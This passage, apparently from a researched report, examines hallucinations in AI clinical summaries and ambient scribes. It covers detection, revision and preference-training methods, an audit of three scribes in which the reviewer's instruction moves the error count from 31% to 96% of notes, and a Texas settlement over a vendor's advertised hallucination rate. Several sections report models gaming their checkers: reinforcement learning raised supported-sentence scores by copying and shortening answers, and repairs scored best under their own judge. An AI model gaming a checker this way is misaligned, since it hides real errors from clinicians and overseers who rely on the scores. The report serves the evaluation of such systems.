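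The second version is safer, because a patient might act on an invented dose, but it no longer mentions that someone had suggested an increase. Both versions also tell the patient to continue antibiotics at home. The hospital course doesn't support this, because she was to have five days of antibiotics and went home on the fifth day.

### Automatic detection in 2024

Cleaning would take much less work if software could find the hallucinations. Hegselmann and colleagues tested GPT-4 and MedCAT, the medical-term tagger that DOSSIER also used, on the 100 AI-written summaries. With its best prompt, GPT-4 found 21.5% of the hallucinated spans, and 13% of its flags were right. MedCAT found 20.3%, and only 3.4% of its flags were right. Many hallucinations were ordinary words, such as "mild" before "pneumonia", which a program that looks for medical terms will usually miss.

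People also find the task hard. The two students' markings of these summaries overlapped with an F1 of only 0.44, while GPT-4's overlapped with the final labels with an F1 of 0.16. Current models would probably do much better than this early GPT-4.

### Revision guided by a detector

A poor detector may still be useful if another model decides what to do with its flags. *Hallucination Detection-Guided Preference Optimization for Clinical Summarization*, from May 2026, tested this on Hegselmann and colleagues' task and test set. Its main experiments used Llama 3.1 8B, a fairly small model:

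1. The model writes a summary of the hospital course.
2. A detector marks the doubtful passages.
3. The model receives the source and the marked draft. It deletes or corrects each marked passage, or keeps it if the source supports it. The instructions also tell it to add important facts that the draft lacks.
4. The detector checks the new version. The cycle repeats until nothing is marked or the system reaches a fixed limit.

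The detector was either MedCAT or a language model with a prompt based on annotation guidelines. Much of the prompt's wording matches Hegselmann and colleagues' guidelines.

Running this cycle for every patient takes time and computing power, so the researchers also used it to produce training data. Preference optimisation trains a model on pairs of texts to make the preferred text in each pair more probable relative to the rejected one.

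Suppose a hospital course describes pneumonia and antibiotics but no leg scan. The model's first draft reads: "You were admitted with pneumonia. Your leg ultrasound was negative. You received antibiotics." The detector marks the second sentence, and the revision leaves it out. The model is then trained with the first draft as the rejected text and the revision as the preferred text. After many such pairs, it should be less likely to invent normal test results, and it no longer needs the detector when writing. But if the hospital course did mention the ultrasound and the detector marked the sentence by mistake, the pair would teach the model to leave out a true finding.

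Clinicians counted the hallucinations in each summary without knowing which method had produced it. They also rated relevance from 1 to 5 on Hegselmann and colleagues' scale, where 4 means one key point is missing and 3 means two are.

| Method (Llama 3.1 8B) | Detector | Hallucinations | Of these, contradictions | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | None | 29 | 8 | 3.23 |
| Training on doctors' summaries | None | 57 | 7 | 3.03 |
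| Revision | None | 31 | 2 | 4.20 |
| Revision | MedCAT | 25 | 1 | 4.13 |
| Revision | Prompted model | 22 | 5 | 3.95 |
| Preference training | MedCAT | 15 | 8 | 3.90 |

Training on the doctors' summaries nearly doubled the number of hallucinations. This is better evidence than Hegselmann and colleagues had that models learn from such texts to add unsupported details.

Asking the model to revise its draft without a detector didn't reduce the total number of hallucinations, which was 31 after revision. Revision with a detector lowered the total to 22 when the detector was the prompted model and 25 when it was the other one, but the test set is small. If revision with the prompted model and revision without a detector produced hallucinations at the same rate, a gap as large as 31 to 22 would still appear about a quarter of the time. The fall from 29 to 15 with preference training is less likely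 to be due to chance.

That fall came entirely from unsupported additions, which dropped from 21 to 7. Contradictions stayed at 8. This could be because MedCAT can't detect a reversed negation, but revision with MedCAT left only one contradiction, so the explanation doesn't fully fit the results.

MedCAT also produced the best training pairs, which is surprising given how badly it performed in 2024. A preferred text only has to be better than the rejected one on average, and much of the improvement may come from the instruction to reread the source. Training on pairs from revision without a detector would have tested this, but the paper doesn't report such a comparison.

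Preference training halved the number of hallucinations for Llama 3.2 3B, from 26 to 13, but only reduced it from 15 to 13 for Gemma 3 4B. Only one clinician labelled these summaries. With a prompt alone, GPT-5 had 36 hallucinations, more than any of the small models. It may have written longer or more detailed summaries, which give more opportunities for error, but the paper doesn't report their length.

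### Repair while the summary is being written: AgenticSum

*AgenticSum*, from February 2026, needs no training. It shortens the source by keeping the sentences with the highest attention scores, then drafts a summary from what remains. It uses a language model to check whether each sentence of the draft is explicitly supported by the source, and an attention score to measure how much the model relied on the source while writing that sentence.

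A token's attention score is the share of its attention that goes to the source rather than to the text the model has already written. A token with 70% of its attention on the source and 30% on the summary so far scores 0.7. The system averages these scores over each sentence and flags any sentence that has too low an average or fails the language model's check. The model then rewrites the flagged sentences.

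The system stops when nothing is flagged, the average attention score barely changes, a round produces no new flags, or it reaches a fixed limit. It can therefore release a summary with some earlier flags unresolved. The rewriting step also works from the shortened source, so it can't restore a fact that the first step removed.

For the human comparison, 23 people read three clinical notes, each with an ordinary AI draft and AgenticSum's revision. They picked the summary with more hallucinations and rated how severe the hallucinations in each summary were, from 1 (none) to 5.

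| Note | Identified the draft as worse | Severity, draft → revision |
|---|---|---|
| Psychiatric | 91.3% | 3.74 → 1.91 |
| Heart and lungs | 78.3% | 3.91 → 2.09 |
| Cancer | 87.0% | 4.13 → 1.96 |

The differences are large, but all three drafts were known to contain hallucinations. The survey therefore shows that AgenticSum can repair a bad draft, but it didn't test whether AgenticSum makes good drafts worse. Few of the raters were doctors. Four had a basic medical degree, and another four, who may include both physicians and researchers, had a doctorate.

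The benefit was much smaller in a larger automatic comparison, in which a Llama model graded summaries of hospital notes on a similar scale. The average hallucination score was 1.88 with AgenticSum and 2.11 with the same underlying model alone. AgenticSum also raised the completeness score slightly, from 3.25 to 3.43 out of 5.

The survey didn't ask about completeness, which matters in one of the paper's examples. A man with severe depression had such bad nausea the night before that he thought of suicide and planned to use carbon monoxide, but neither the first draft nor AgenticSum's revision mentions the suicidal thoughts or the plan. The first draft also invented a history of car accidents and a "Dr. Stern", and it called the physical examination normal. AgenticSum removed the inventions and replaced "normal" with the actual findings. Despite this omission, the paper's hallucination score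 for the summary improved from 4.2 to 1.8, and factual consistency rose from 2.1 to 4.3.

### Answers made of copied sentences

Another approach is to copy sentences from the record unchanged. *KR Labs at ArchEHR-QA 2025* (Kovács, Schmitt and Recski, 2025) describes a system that does this, which was entered in a competition to answer questions about patients using excerpts from their hospital notes. Answers could have at most 75 words and had to cite the sentences they relied on.

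Google's Gemma 3 27B picked the relevant sentences and wrote a short template for the answer. The system inserted the sentences into the template word for word. If the result was too long, the model condensed it. Kovács and colleagues acknowledge that this happened often, which means many of the final answers weren't purely quotations.

A system that copies text can still choose the wrong sentences. The system cited 57% of the sentences that human annotators considered essential, and 48% of its citations were to essential sentences. The organisers' own system, a larger Llama model, cited only 22% of the essential sentences, but 72% of its citations were to essential sentences.

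Accurate quotations can also produce a false answer. In a published example, the template introduces the copied sentences as the reasons for a patient's emergency surgery. The first sentence gives the real reason, a ruptured aneurysm of the aorta. The third describes how well the surgical wound is healing, which can't be a reason for the surgery. A checker that compared each copied sentence with the record would pass all of them, because the mistake is in the line that introduces them. Kovács and colleagues recommend checking the template as well.

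Quotations can also go out of date. If Mr Hale's doctor replaced amoxicillin with another antibiotic on the second day, the sentence "He has started amoxicillin 500 mg" would still be an exact copy from his record. Showing the date of each quotation would help only if the reader knows that a later note exists.

### Summaries with references to the record

A summary can also be in the model's own words and cite the notes behind it. In *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models*, Verma, Alsentzer and colleagues (2025) tested this on patients with heart failure. GPT-4o searched recent notes for a fixed list of items, such as the type of heart failure and current drugs. It then combined the results into a summary, with the type and date of each source note at the bottom.

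Eight physicians answered 19 questions about each of eight patients. They had the summary and the record for half of the patients and only the record for the others. The summary made no significant difference to speed or accuracy. They took 9.5 minutes per patient with it and 10.3 without, and answered 86.7% of the questions correctly with it and 88.1% without.

The physicians praised the references but often didn't follow them. When they had a summary, they answered 69.5% of the questions without opening the record. Their answers from the summary were about as accurate as those from the record (88.0% against 86.4%), so relying on the summary did no measurable harm. But physicians can't use a reference to catch a hallucination unless they look it up. They couldn't click on the references and had to scroll to the bottom of the summary to read them. GPT-4o also wrote the references, so those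 could be wrong too.

References are even less help with omissions, because a missing fact has no reference to follow. The physicians seem to have known this, since they relied on the summary for 82.7% of answers about heart procedures but only 27.6% of answers about reasons to avoid ACE inhibitors, a common group of heart drugs. To answer the ACE inhibitor question, they often had to be sure the record contained no such reason. One physician found a summary "completely wrong" and became wary of the others. Another largely stopped using a summary that gave "NA" as the type of heart failure for a patient who had the disease.

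### When the same checker repairs and scores

| Method | What guided the writing or repair | What scored the result |
|---|---|---|
| Cleaned training data | Two students' labels | The same students, blind to the model |
| Detector-guided revision and training | MedCAT or a prompted model | Clinicians, blind to the method |
| AgenticSum | Attention and a language model | Survey participants, and a Llama judge |
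| Copied answers | A language model's choice of sentences | Annotators' choice of sentences, and similarity to reference answers |
| Summaries with references | A list of items for heart failure | Physicians' answers, against a careful chart review |

None of these methods was evaluated only with its own detector. AgenticSum's automatic comparison comes closest, because a Llama model graded text that another Llama model had written. In the study of detector-guided revision, the clinicians and the prompted detector followed similar guidelines, so both would miss any harmful kind of statement that those guidelines allowed.

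In *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat (2026) measured how much the choice of judge can affect the results. They used RAGTruth, a public set of AI answers and summaries, mostly on non-medical subjects, with hallucinations marked by people. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 32B checked each claim in 916 answers. The system then deleted the unsupported claims, replaced them with text from the source or had a smaller Qwen model rewrite them. Three models judged the results, including the same Qwen 2.5 32B with a different prompt. The last three columns show how far the share of answers with a hallucination fell, in percentage points.

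| Repair | Claims kept | Qwen judge | Llama judge | Gemma judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | 62.0% | 39.2 | 26.1 | 4.3 |
| Replace with source text | 71.6% | 31.7 | 22.3 | 2.8 |
| Rewrite | 79.3% | 28.4 | 20.9 | 1.5 |

Every repair scored best when judged by the model that had guided it. Gemma is a poor comparison because it found hallucinations in about 99% of the original answers and in nearly all the repaired ones. The gap between Qwen and Llama is more informative, although it may only reflect a difference in strictness. *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?* (2024) suggests that a judge can also mislead by relying on information from its training instead of the source. Models from the same family may have learned the same errors.

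Revising an answer repeatedly until a checker accepts it can also make the answer worse in ways the checker doesn't detect. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) describes a system that checks answers against guidelines for heart disease. After correction, 96% to 99% of its final answers contained no flagged claims. But an audit of 160 claims that the checker had rejected found that the system had cleanly corrected only 38 of the 59 that really were hallucinations. It had also turned 15 correct claims into errors because the checker had wrongly rejected them. Another 11 claims were medically defensible but absent from the guidelines, and the system had typically weakened them until the checker accepted them.

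### When a summary gains faithfulness by saying less

In Mulakkayala and colleagues' table, the repair that keeps the least text gets the best score from every judge. It deleted every claim the checker flagged, and many of those claims were sound. Of the flagged claims that the researchers could match to human labels, 60% contained no marked hallucination.

Rewriting a claim can keep the part that the source supports. One answer stated that a woman "was arrested on March 26 and could face 15 years in prison", but the source supported only the prison term. Deleting the claim removed both parts, while rewriting it kept the prison term. Replacing claims with source text was less reliable. In one restaurant description, a complaint about the menu replaced a claim about the atmosphere, and the study's measure of retained content counted the replacement as a kept claim.

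Training can produce the same effect in a less visible way. In *Copying Is Not Grounding*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) trained models to maximise the share of sentences that a checker found supported. A model can raise this share by copying. If *s*ₐ is the share of supported sentences among those the model writes itself, *s*꜀ the share among those it copies, and ρ the proportion of sentences it copies, the score is

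$$R = s_a + \rho\,(s_c - s_a)$$

In RAGTruth, people marked hallucinations in 12.2% of the sentences that models wrote themselves and 1.9% of those they copied, so *s*ₐ is 0.878 and *s*꜀ is 0.981. If a model goes from copying 20% of its sentences to copying 80%, its score rises from 90% to 96%, even though the sentences it writes itself are no more reliable.

That is roughly what happened in training. The figures below are for Qwen3.5-9B on general-knowledge questions. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for high-scoring answers, while preference training uses pairs, as in the clinical study.

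| Training | Supported sentences | Words copied | Answer length | Expected answers found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1% | 38.8% | 74 words | 45.5% |
| Reinforcement learning | 98.9% | 72.8% | 14 words | 27.6% |
| Preference training | 94.6% | 53.4% | 56 words | 41.8% |

Preference training had a milder effect than reinforcement learning, but it still made the answers shorter and less useful. The clinical study also trained its model to favor texts with fewer flags, but it doesn't report how long the summaries were or how much they copied. Reassuringly, relevance ratings were higher after preference training than with a prompt alone. Among the revised summaries, however, relevance fell as hallucinations did, from 4.20 without a detector to 3.95 with the better detector. The differences are small but consistent with the loss of usefulness seen in the answers.

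Copying has a further drawback in summaries for patients, who may not understand the doctors' wording. After Llama 2 was trained on Hegselmann and colleagues' cleaned examples, its summaries averaged 1.68 unexplained medical terms, up from 1.05. With 20 summaries, the increase could be due to chance, but a model trained to stay closer to its source may also keep more of the source's vocabulary.

Pham and colleagues found that penalising copying didn't help by itself, because the model then declined to answer 64.5% of the questions. They had more success rewarding only supported sentences that the model wrote itself and that added something to the question. In the median test, the share of unsupported statements among the model's own sentences fell by 38%, and the number of supported ones rose by 46%. Both figures come from checkers not used in training. None of the five test sets consists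 of patient records.

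## An audit of three AI scribes, and how the review standard changes the count

Mulakkayala and colleagues found that a repair method's apparent benefit depends on which model scores the result. Error rates for commercial AI scribes also depend on the reviewer. *One note in three*, the August 2026 audit whose notes Fox and colleagues used to test their judges, reports at least one error in 31.3% of the notes written by three products. When the researchers gave one of their reviewing models a different instruction, it found errors in 96.5% of a sample of the same notes.

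The lead author, Sebastian Fox, a physician at the evaluation company Composo, designed and ran the audit and did most of the clinical checks. A high error rate could help Composo's business, much as a low one helps a scribe vendor's. The audit used no Composo product. The company has released the prompts, the code and all the errors counted, so other researchers can repeat the method. They can't recheck the figures for each scribe, because the company has not released the notes or named the scribes.

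### How the audit counted errors

The audit used 142 consultations: 57 from PriMock, 45 from ACI-Bench, and 40 that the team wrote. Scribes B and C worked from replayed audio. Scribe A worked from transcripts and wrote each note in two formats, which is why there are 565 notes. None of the scribes had access to a patient record.

1. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 compared every note with its transcript twelve times. Eleven passes each looked for one kind of error, and the twelfth looked for anything else. Together they produced 13,678 suspected errors.
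2. The same model discarded those it considered unimportant, which left 5,898.
3. Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 separately reviewed each remaining suspicion. Their instructions were to reject it if there was any defensible reason to do so, and to reject it when in doubt.
4. Where the two disagreed, GPT-5.4 decided.

The panel upheld about one in ten findings, 618 in total. These came from 177 notes, a rate of 31.3% (95% confidence interval 27.0% to 35.6%).

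The count excludes any error that all twelve passes missed, and nobody checked the 7,780 suspected errors that the first model discarded. The true rate is therefore probably higher, even by the panel's own standard, unless the panel wrongly confirmed many suspected errors.

Some of the errors might not occur in a hospital. In 93 findings, a scribe had invented the patient's name or sex, which a product connected to the patient's record could usually look up. In another 44, a scribe had converted a phrase such as "yesterday" into a calendar date, which a scribe in ordinary use could do correctly because it would have the date of the visit. Without these two groups, the share of notes with an error falls to 24.8%. This figure is not an estimate of the error rate for a connected product, because access to the record might prevent other errors too and might not prevent all of these.

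The rates for Scribes A, B and C were 21.3%, 40.4% and 42.3%. Fox and colleagues decline to rank the products, partly because Scribe A worked from a transcript and so could not make speech-recognition errors. The order also changes when invented identities and dates are excluded, with Scribe C's rate falling to 30.3% and Scribe B's to 31.9%, the highest of the three.

### The clinicians' checks

Fox reviewed 30 suspected errors without knowing the panel's verdicts and agreed with 20 of the 21 that the panel had upheld. An independent clinician then reviewed a different sample and agreed with all 12 upheld errors in it. These results are good, but the samples are so small that the results are statistically compatible with true agreement rates as low as 77% and 76%, respectively.

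Both samples also contained errors that the panel had rated important but rejected. Fox considered all nine of these genuine, and the independent clinician considered all four genuine. The panel rejected 1,697 such errors, so it may have rejected many genuine ones.

The two clinicians accepted 45 of the 46 items they saw. Nearly all the suspicions may have been sound, or clinicians may tend to agree when someone shows them a possible error. Including some deliberately invented errors in the samples would have helped to distinguish these explanations, but there were none. In another study that Fox and colleagues cite, ten clinicians judged whether flagged documentation errors were genuine, and their agreement was low (Gwet's AC1 of 0.24), so one clinician's verdict is weak evidence of whether an error is genuine.

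The independent clinician took 44 minutes to review 16 items. Each error that the clinician could settle from the note and a short quotation took less than 90 seconds. A missing diagnosis took almost 14 minutes, because the clinician had to read the whole transcript to be sure that the doctor had stated one.

### The main kinds of error

The researchers grouped the findings by the similarity of their descriptions. The table gives the five largest groups and two others.

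| Kind of error | Findings | Consultations | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allergies and medicines | 111 | 33 | An allergy to aspirin, from an inaudible answer |
| Invented name or sex | 93 | 34 | An inaudible name became "Gemzar", a brand of chemotherapy |
| Missing diagnosis | 53 | 22 | The doctor suggested gastroenteritis, but the note had only the advice |
| Invented dates | 44 | 17 | "Yesterday" became 9 August 2026 |
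| History recorded as an examination | 42 | 10 | Physical findings from a telephone call |
| Planned tests recorded as done | 32 | 11 | An ECG that staff had still to arrange |
| Retracted treatment recorded as given | 11 | 1 | A splint the doctor had decided against |

The aspirin allergy is one of the most dangerous errors in the audit. The patient had chest pain, and their answer about allergies was inaudible on the recording. Scribe B noted a definite allergy to aspirin, which is a standard early treatment for a suspected heart attack. A colleague who trusted the note might withhold aspirin. Among the other errors in this group, Scribe C replaced ibuprofen with nifedipine, a blood pressure drug that nobody had mentioned, and Scribe B halved a dose of paracetamol.

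Scribes B and C both recorded physical examinations for telephone consultations. During one call, the doctor explained that they would normally examine the patient at this point but couldn't. Scribe C's note still included a physical examination section describing the rash, which presented what the patient reported as something the doctor saw. A checker that searches the transcript for a rash may well miss this error, because the patient and doctor did talk about one. The researchers don't know how many of the 142 consultations took place by telephone, so they can't calculate a rate for this error.

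The error about the retracted splint would also be hard for a simple checker to catch. The doctor proposed a thumb spica, a splint that keeps the thumb still, then immediately changed to a brace. Scribes A and B recorded the spica as applied. The words "thumb spica" are in the transcript, so the checker has to detect the correction that follows them. Abridge's *The Science of Confabulation Elimination*, a white paper from another scribe vendor, gives a similar example in which a patient names Prozac and then corrects it to Lexapro. All 11 findings about the splint come from one consultation and amount to about two separate errors, so they show that this can happen but can't be used to estimate how often.

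Recording a plan as a completed action can also mislead the next doctor. If the note records an ECG as done, a colleague may assume that it was normal or wait for a result that will never arrive. In another case, the doctor and patient discussed choosing between two antibiotics, and Scribe C listed both as prescribed. The audit probably undercounts these errors more than most, because a loosely worded plan often has some defensible reading. The panel upheld only 4.5% of the suspicions that a note had turned a plan or possibility into a fact, compared with 32.2% of those about a wrong dose or measurement, where the number is either right or wrong.

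The panel also upheld a smaller share of suspected omissions (6.1%) than of suspected inventions (24.6%). One reason is that it did not count a fact as missing if the fact appeared anywhere in the note. This rule accounted for ten of the 40 rejected omissions in a sample. Omissions make up 23.1% of the panel's findings, but between 54% and 86% of findings in the earlier audits that Fox and colleagues compare, which relied on human reviewers.

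Counting by note gives a closer match with at least one earlier study. The audit found an omission in 15.4% of notes. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, physicians who assessed drafts from their own clinics reported accidental omissions in 18%. The methods differ so much that the match may be a coincidence.

### Changing only the instruction

To find out how much their standard affected the count, Fox and colleagues selected 115 of the notes, with all 1,295 suspected errors that the panel had reviewed in them. They gave these suspected errors to Claude Opus 5 again with the same notes and transcripts, changing only the instruction and the closing question.

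The original instruction was to refute the accusation if possible. Paraphrases, normal documentation conventions, justified clinical inferences and anything clinically immaterial did not count as errors. The new instruction was to uphold the accusation if a reasonable reviewer would want the error corrected before the note entered the record, even if it was minor or arguable. The paper calls the first instruction strict and the second lenient. These words describe how the accusation is treated, so the "lenient" reviewer is harder on the scribe. The names "refute" and "correct" are less confusing.

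| Reviewer | Instruction | Suspected errors upheld | Notes flagged | Findings per note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Refute | 9.3% | 27.8% | 1.05 |
| GPT-5.5 | Refute | 17.8% | 54.8% | 2.00 |
| Full panel | Refute | 10.3% | 27.8% | 1.17 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Correct | 79.0% | 96.5% | 8.90 |

With the new instruction but the same notes and evidence, Claude Opus 5 upheld 902 errors that it had previously rejected, and it rejected none that it had previously upheld.

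The new instruction settled doubtful cases against the note instead of in its favor, counted minor errors, and dropped the list of acceptable departures from the transcript. The experiment can't separate the effects of these changes, but one result suggests that counting minor errors matters a lot. The panel upheld 4.3% of the suspicions about text under the wrong heading, while the "correct" reviewer upheld 88.5%. Such text is easy to defend as harmless, but most people who noticed it would move it.

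For the same reason, the 96.5% figure means that nearly every note contained something a careful reader might want to change, not that nearly every note was dangerous. The figure is also based on suspected problems already found by twelve searches, and a person reading the note once would not find them all.

Neither figure is the true error rate, and Fox and colleagues do not claim that it is, as there is no outside answer key to check against. A hospital may need both counts. The number of errors that remain after a determined attempt to defend the note is useful for deciding whether a product is safe enough to buy, while the number of things that need correcting is a better guide to how much editing its clinicians will have to do.

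The choice of model matters too. With the "refute" instruction, GPT-5.5 flagged almost twice as many notes as Claude Opus 5.

If a hospital switched reviewing models, its measured error rate could double even with the same scribe. Using a panel did not average out this difference, as the panel flagged as many notes as Claude Opus 5 alone. This was partly because GPT-5.4 gave the same verdict as Claude in 531 of the 812 disagreements across the whole audit.

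Comparisons between products also depend on the review standard. The panel upheld a share of suspected errors that was 4.5 times as high for the worst scribe as for the best. Under the "correct" instruction, the ratio was only 1.2, and Scribes B and C swapped ranks. The researchers ran the panel only once, so it is unclear how much the results would vary if they repeated the audit unchanged.

### Whether a reasonable inference is an error

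Reviewers still dispute whether a reasonable medical inference counts as a hallucination. *Beyond Literal Summarization*, an April 2026 paper by Vachhani and colleagues at the documentation vendor Augnito, argues that many supposed hallucinations are sound clinical reasoning. They had a language model write notes from 100 consultation transcripts and compared two versions of an LLM judge. The average hallucination rate was 35.2% when the judge accepted only what someone had explicitly stated, and 9.1% when it also accepted reasonable medical inferences. Human annotators found a rate of 10.4%.

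The main example is a man with burning pain in his upper abdomen that is worse after meals and at night. He has taken ibuprofen almost daily for six months, often without food. The doctor stops the ibuprofen, orders a test for *H. pylori*, a bacterium that causes ulcers, and starts a drug to protect the stomach. The doctor never names a diagnosis, but the AI-written note lists peptic ulcer disease and acid reflux. The literal judge marked both as hallucinations.

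Vachhani and colleagues reply that a clinical note is an interpretation of the consultation, and that a clinician would normally record a working diagnosis. If developers penalise models for doing so, the models may learn to write notes that match the transcript but leave out the reasoning a colleague needs. A high error rate would also mislead anyone choosing a product if most of the counted errors were valid inferences.

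Part of this argument is hard to dispute, because rejecting a claim for using a synonym is a mistake whether or not a checker should allow inference. The literal judge rejected "lisinopril" because the patient had used the brand name Zestril, and "nausea without emesis" because nobody had said "emesis" (vomiting). Of the ten claims in the published example that only the literal judge rejected, five were rejected over differences in wording like these.

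The fall from 35.2% to 9.1% doesn't measure the effect of accepting inferences alone, because the more permissive judge also had a database of medical terms and drug names and searched every section of the note's facts for support, not just the matching one. The judge and the human annotators each rejected about 10% of claims, but not necessarily the same ones. The paper doesn't report how often they agreed on individual claims.

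The real dispute is over the other five claims. One is "Alert, in no acute distress", which the note lists as an objective finding. The permissive judge accepts this phrase when the patient's vital signs are normal, but the published transcript contains no vital signs. The doctor could see the patient and may well have agreed with the phrase, but a colleague who reads it later will assume the doctor observed it and cannot tell that a model supplied it.

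The best argument for the strict view is that a reasonable inference can still mislead, because the note presents it in the same way as an observation. The rule in *Beyond Literal Summarization* gives "Likely PUD" (peptic ulcer disease) as an acceptable inference, but the example note omits the "likely". A later doctor could mistake the possibility for an established diagnosis and stop looking for other causes of the pain.

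The same note contains two details that are harder to defend. It gives the man's age as 54, which is not in the transcript, and his smoking history as 15 pack-years. A pack-year is a pack a day for a year, and the man said only that he had smoked for about fifteen years. If he smoked half a pack a day, the right figure is 7.5. The paper's list of example claims omits both details but includes two clear fabrications, a family history of colorectal cancer and an allergy to sulfonamides, to show that the permissive judge still catches real errors. Those fabrications are not in the published note, so they are weak evidence of how the judge handles the subtler errors in it.

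Some clinicians share the concern behind the strict view. *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, a hospital outpatient trial, found that 47% of the staff who answered a survey reported hallucinations. One medical officer complained that the scribe "jumped to conclusions that were not my own". Others accepted such departures as long as they could review the draft.

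Regulators draw a similar line, but they use it to decide which products need regulation rather than which sentences are errors. *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026), guidance from the UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), says that a scribe that summarises consultations is not a medical device if its maker doesn't intend it to add information "beyond what was discussed during the encounter". Australia's Therapeutic Goods Administration (TGA) exempts scribes that add no clinical content "not explicitly stated by the health professional", and considers one that generates clinical conclusions likely to be a medical device. The MHRA accepts that an unintended output doesn't by itself change a product's purpose, but a vendor that promotes inferred diagnoses as a feature may find it harder to argue that its product only summarises.

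Abridge takes a middle position and sorts claims into five levels of support: directly supported, reasonable inference, questionable inference, unmentioned and contradicted. An inference is reasonable if most clinicians would confidently make it from the transcript alone. Its example is a note that mentions diabetes because the doctor and patient discussed metformin and blood sugar tests. Even this inference is not certain, since doctors also prescribe metformin to people with prediabetes. Abridge concedes that clinicians may disagree about particular inferences. It grades the possible harm separately.

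Applying one rule about inference to the whole note is probably a mistake. In the assessment, an inferred diagnosis can be useful if the note marks it as possible and the doctor confirms it. But a scribe that can also infer examination findings may record a physical examination that never happened, even for a telephone call. Only the doctor who saw the patient knows whether they had made a diagnosis they didn't say aloud, so a judge can't determine this from the transcript.

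Fox and colleagues favour neither standard. However, they told their panel to excuse justified inferences, so their 31.3% can't be dismissed as the result of reviewers reading too literally.

### What a published rate has to disclose

NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* advises organisations to ask suppliers for evidence on their "rate of errors, omissions and other dysfunctions" but, as Fox and colleagues point out, doesn't provide a standard for calculating that rate. Two suppliers could honestly report figures that are barely comparable. *Beyond human ears*, a review of the risks of AI scribes, notes that some studies count only factual inaccuracies as hallucinations, while others include omissions.

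A supplier should first disclose what it counted, since a share of notes, such as the audit's 31.3%, can't be compared with a share of sentences, such as CREOLA's 1.47%. Counting repeated findings also raises the error rate. Several of the audit's twelve passes often reported the same mistake, so its 618 findings (1.09 per note) correspond to about 265 separate errors (0.47 per note).

The full instructions given to the reviewers, whether people or models, are just as important. They should at least specify whether a reasonable inference counts as an error, whether a minor error counts, whether a fact in the wrong section counts as missing, and what to do when in doubt. If a model did the reviewing, buyers also need its name and version. Results under two standards are better still. For example, Fox and colleagues cite a vendor's preprint that reports errors in 24.4% of notes according to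 an automated reviewer and 6.2% according to clinicians working without one.

The reviewers did not check for errors in medical codes or for stigmatising language, so buyers should treat the rates of both as unknown rather than zero.

The choice of consultations can change the overall error rate as much as the choice of product. The audit found errors in 43.4% of notes from the PriMock consultations, but in 13.5% of notes from ten consultations that one author wrote without knowing which traps the other consultations contained. The supplier should also state whether the scribe had the patient's record and when it wrote the notes. The researchers had no version number for any of the three products, and any of them may have changed since.

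A scribe's error rate is also hard to interpret without one for clinicians. Fox and colleagues had no clinician-written notes for comparison, but they cite a vendor's study that found hallucinations in 31% of its AI notes and 20% of physicians' notes on the same consultations. The comparison makes the 31% much less alarming, though the physicians' rate may be high because the reviewers counted things that clinicians reasonably add.

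Finally, an audit needs enough notes to support the decision that depends on it. With 115 notes, the 95% confidence interval ran from 20.5% to 36.6%, too wide to distinguish two products whose error rates differ by ten percentage points. The model calls for the whole audit cost about $530, or less than a dollar a note, so a hospital could afford to repeat it on its own consultations if its privacy rules allow.

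## What vendors claim and who checks: Texas and Ontario

A hospital that can't run its own audit has to rely on the vendor's figures or on a public authority that has checked them. The Texas attorney general investigated one vendor's advertised hallucination rate in 2024, and Ontario's procurement agency tested AI scribes before approving 20 vendors. Neither authority made vendors check every draft against its source, and both left clinicians to catch the errors in individual drafts, as England's health service also does. The available evidence suggests that clinicians miss many of these errors.

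### The Pieces settlement

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells software that summarises hospital patients' condition and treatment for staff. The company advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 in 100,000. According to the Texas Attorney General's *Attorney General Ken Paxton Reaches Settlement in First-of-its-Kind Healthcare Generative AI Investigation* (2024), an investigation found that its accuracy figures were "likely inaccurate". At least four major Texas hospitals had been sending Pieces their patients' data in real time.

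The company also advertised a "critical hallucination rate" below 0.001%, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*. That is 1 in 100,000, the same as its figure for severe hallucinations, so a hospital could not tell from the figures how the two categories differed.

When Pieces Technologies announced its millionth summary, it contractually guaranteed a severe hallucination rate below 0.1%. By September 2024, it had produced more than 5.4 million summaries and was advertising a rate below 0.001%, a limit a hundred times lower. Either better software or a narrower definition of "severe" could explain the change.

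Under the settlement, Pieces paid nothing and denied wrongdoing. For five years, it must disclose what any accuracy metric in its advertising means and how it calculated the figure. It can instead have an outside auditor substantiate the claim, according to the law firm Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI*. It must also tell customers about its products' intended uses, known limitations and risks to patients. Pieces can ask to end the agreement after one year.

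Pieces replied that the attorney general's press release misrepresented the agreement, which the company said concerned only how it reported hallucination rates, not whether its products were safe. It also told The HIPAA Journal, as reported in *Texas Attorney General Resolves Investigation of GenAI Healthcare Technology Firm*, that the industry had no common system for classifying hallucinations in hospital summaries by risk. This is a fair point, since it is hard to prove a rate false without an agreed definition, but it also means that the rate tells a hospital little unless it knows which definition Pieces used.

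The attorney general's announcement gave no alternative rate. A Pieces spokesperson told Healthcare Dive that the investigation included an interview and extensive documents on the company's metrics and calculations. The attorney general's office didn't respond to the outlet's questions about its methods. It is unclear whether investigators found more severe errors than Pieces had reported or only decided that the company's evidence was too weak.

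The disclosures could show what the 100,000 refers to. If it meant sentences and a summary had 20 of them, the advertised limit would allow a severe hallucination in one summary in 5,000. The disclosures could also show whether Pieces counted errors before or after its physicians corrected them. The definition of "severe" matters at least as much, because changing only the review standard moved one scribe audit's result from 28% of notes to 96%.

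For comparison, the CREOLA doctors found about 650 major hallucinations per 100,000 sentences. That makes Pieces' figure unusual, but not necessarily wrong, because the doctors studied a different product and used their own definition of a major error.

### How large a sample the claim needs

Pieces described its method to Healthcare Dive:

1. The system picks summaries at random.
2. An "adversarial" AI, which looks for faults in the first model's work, compares each summary with the medical record and flags any that may contain a severe hallucination.
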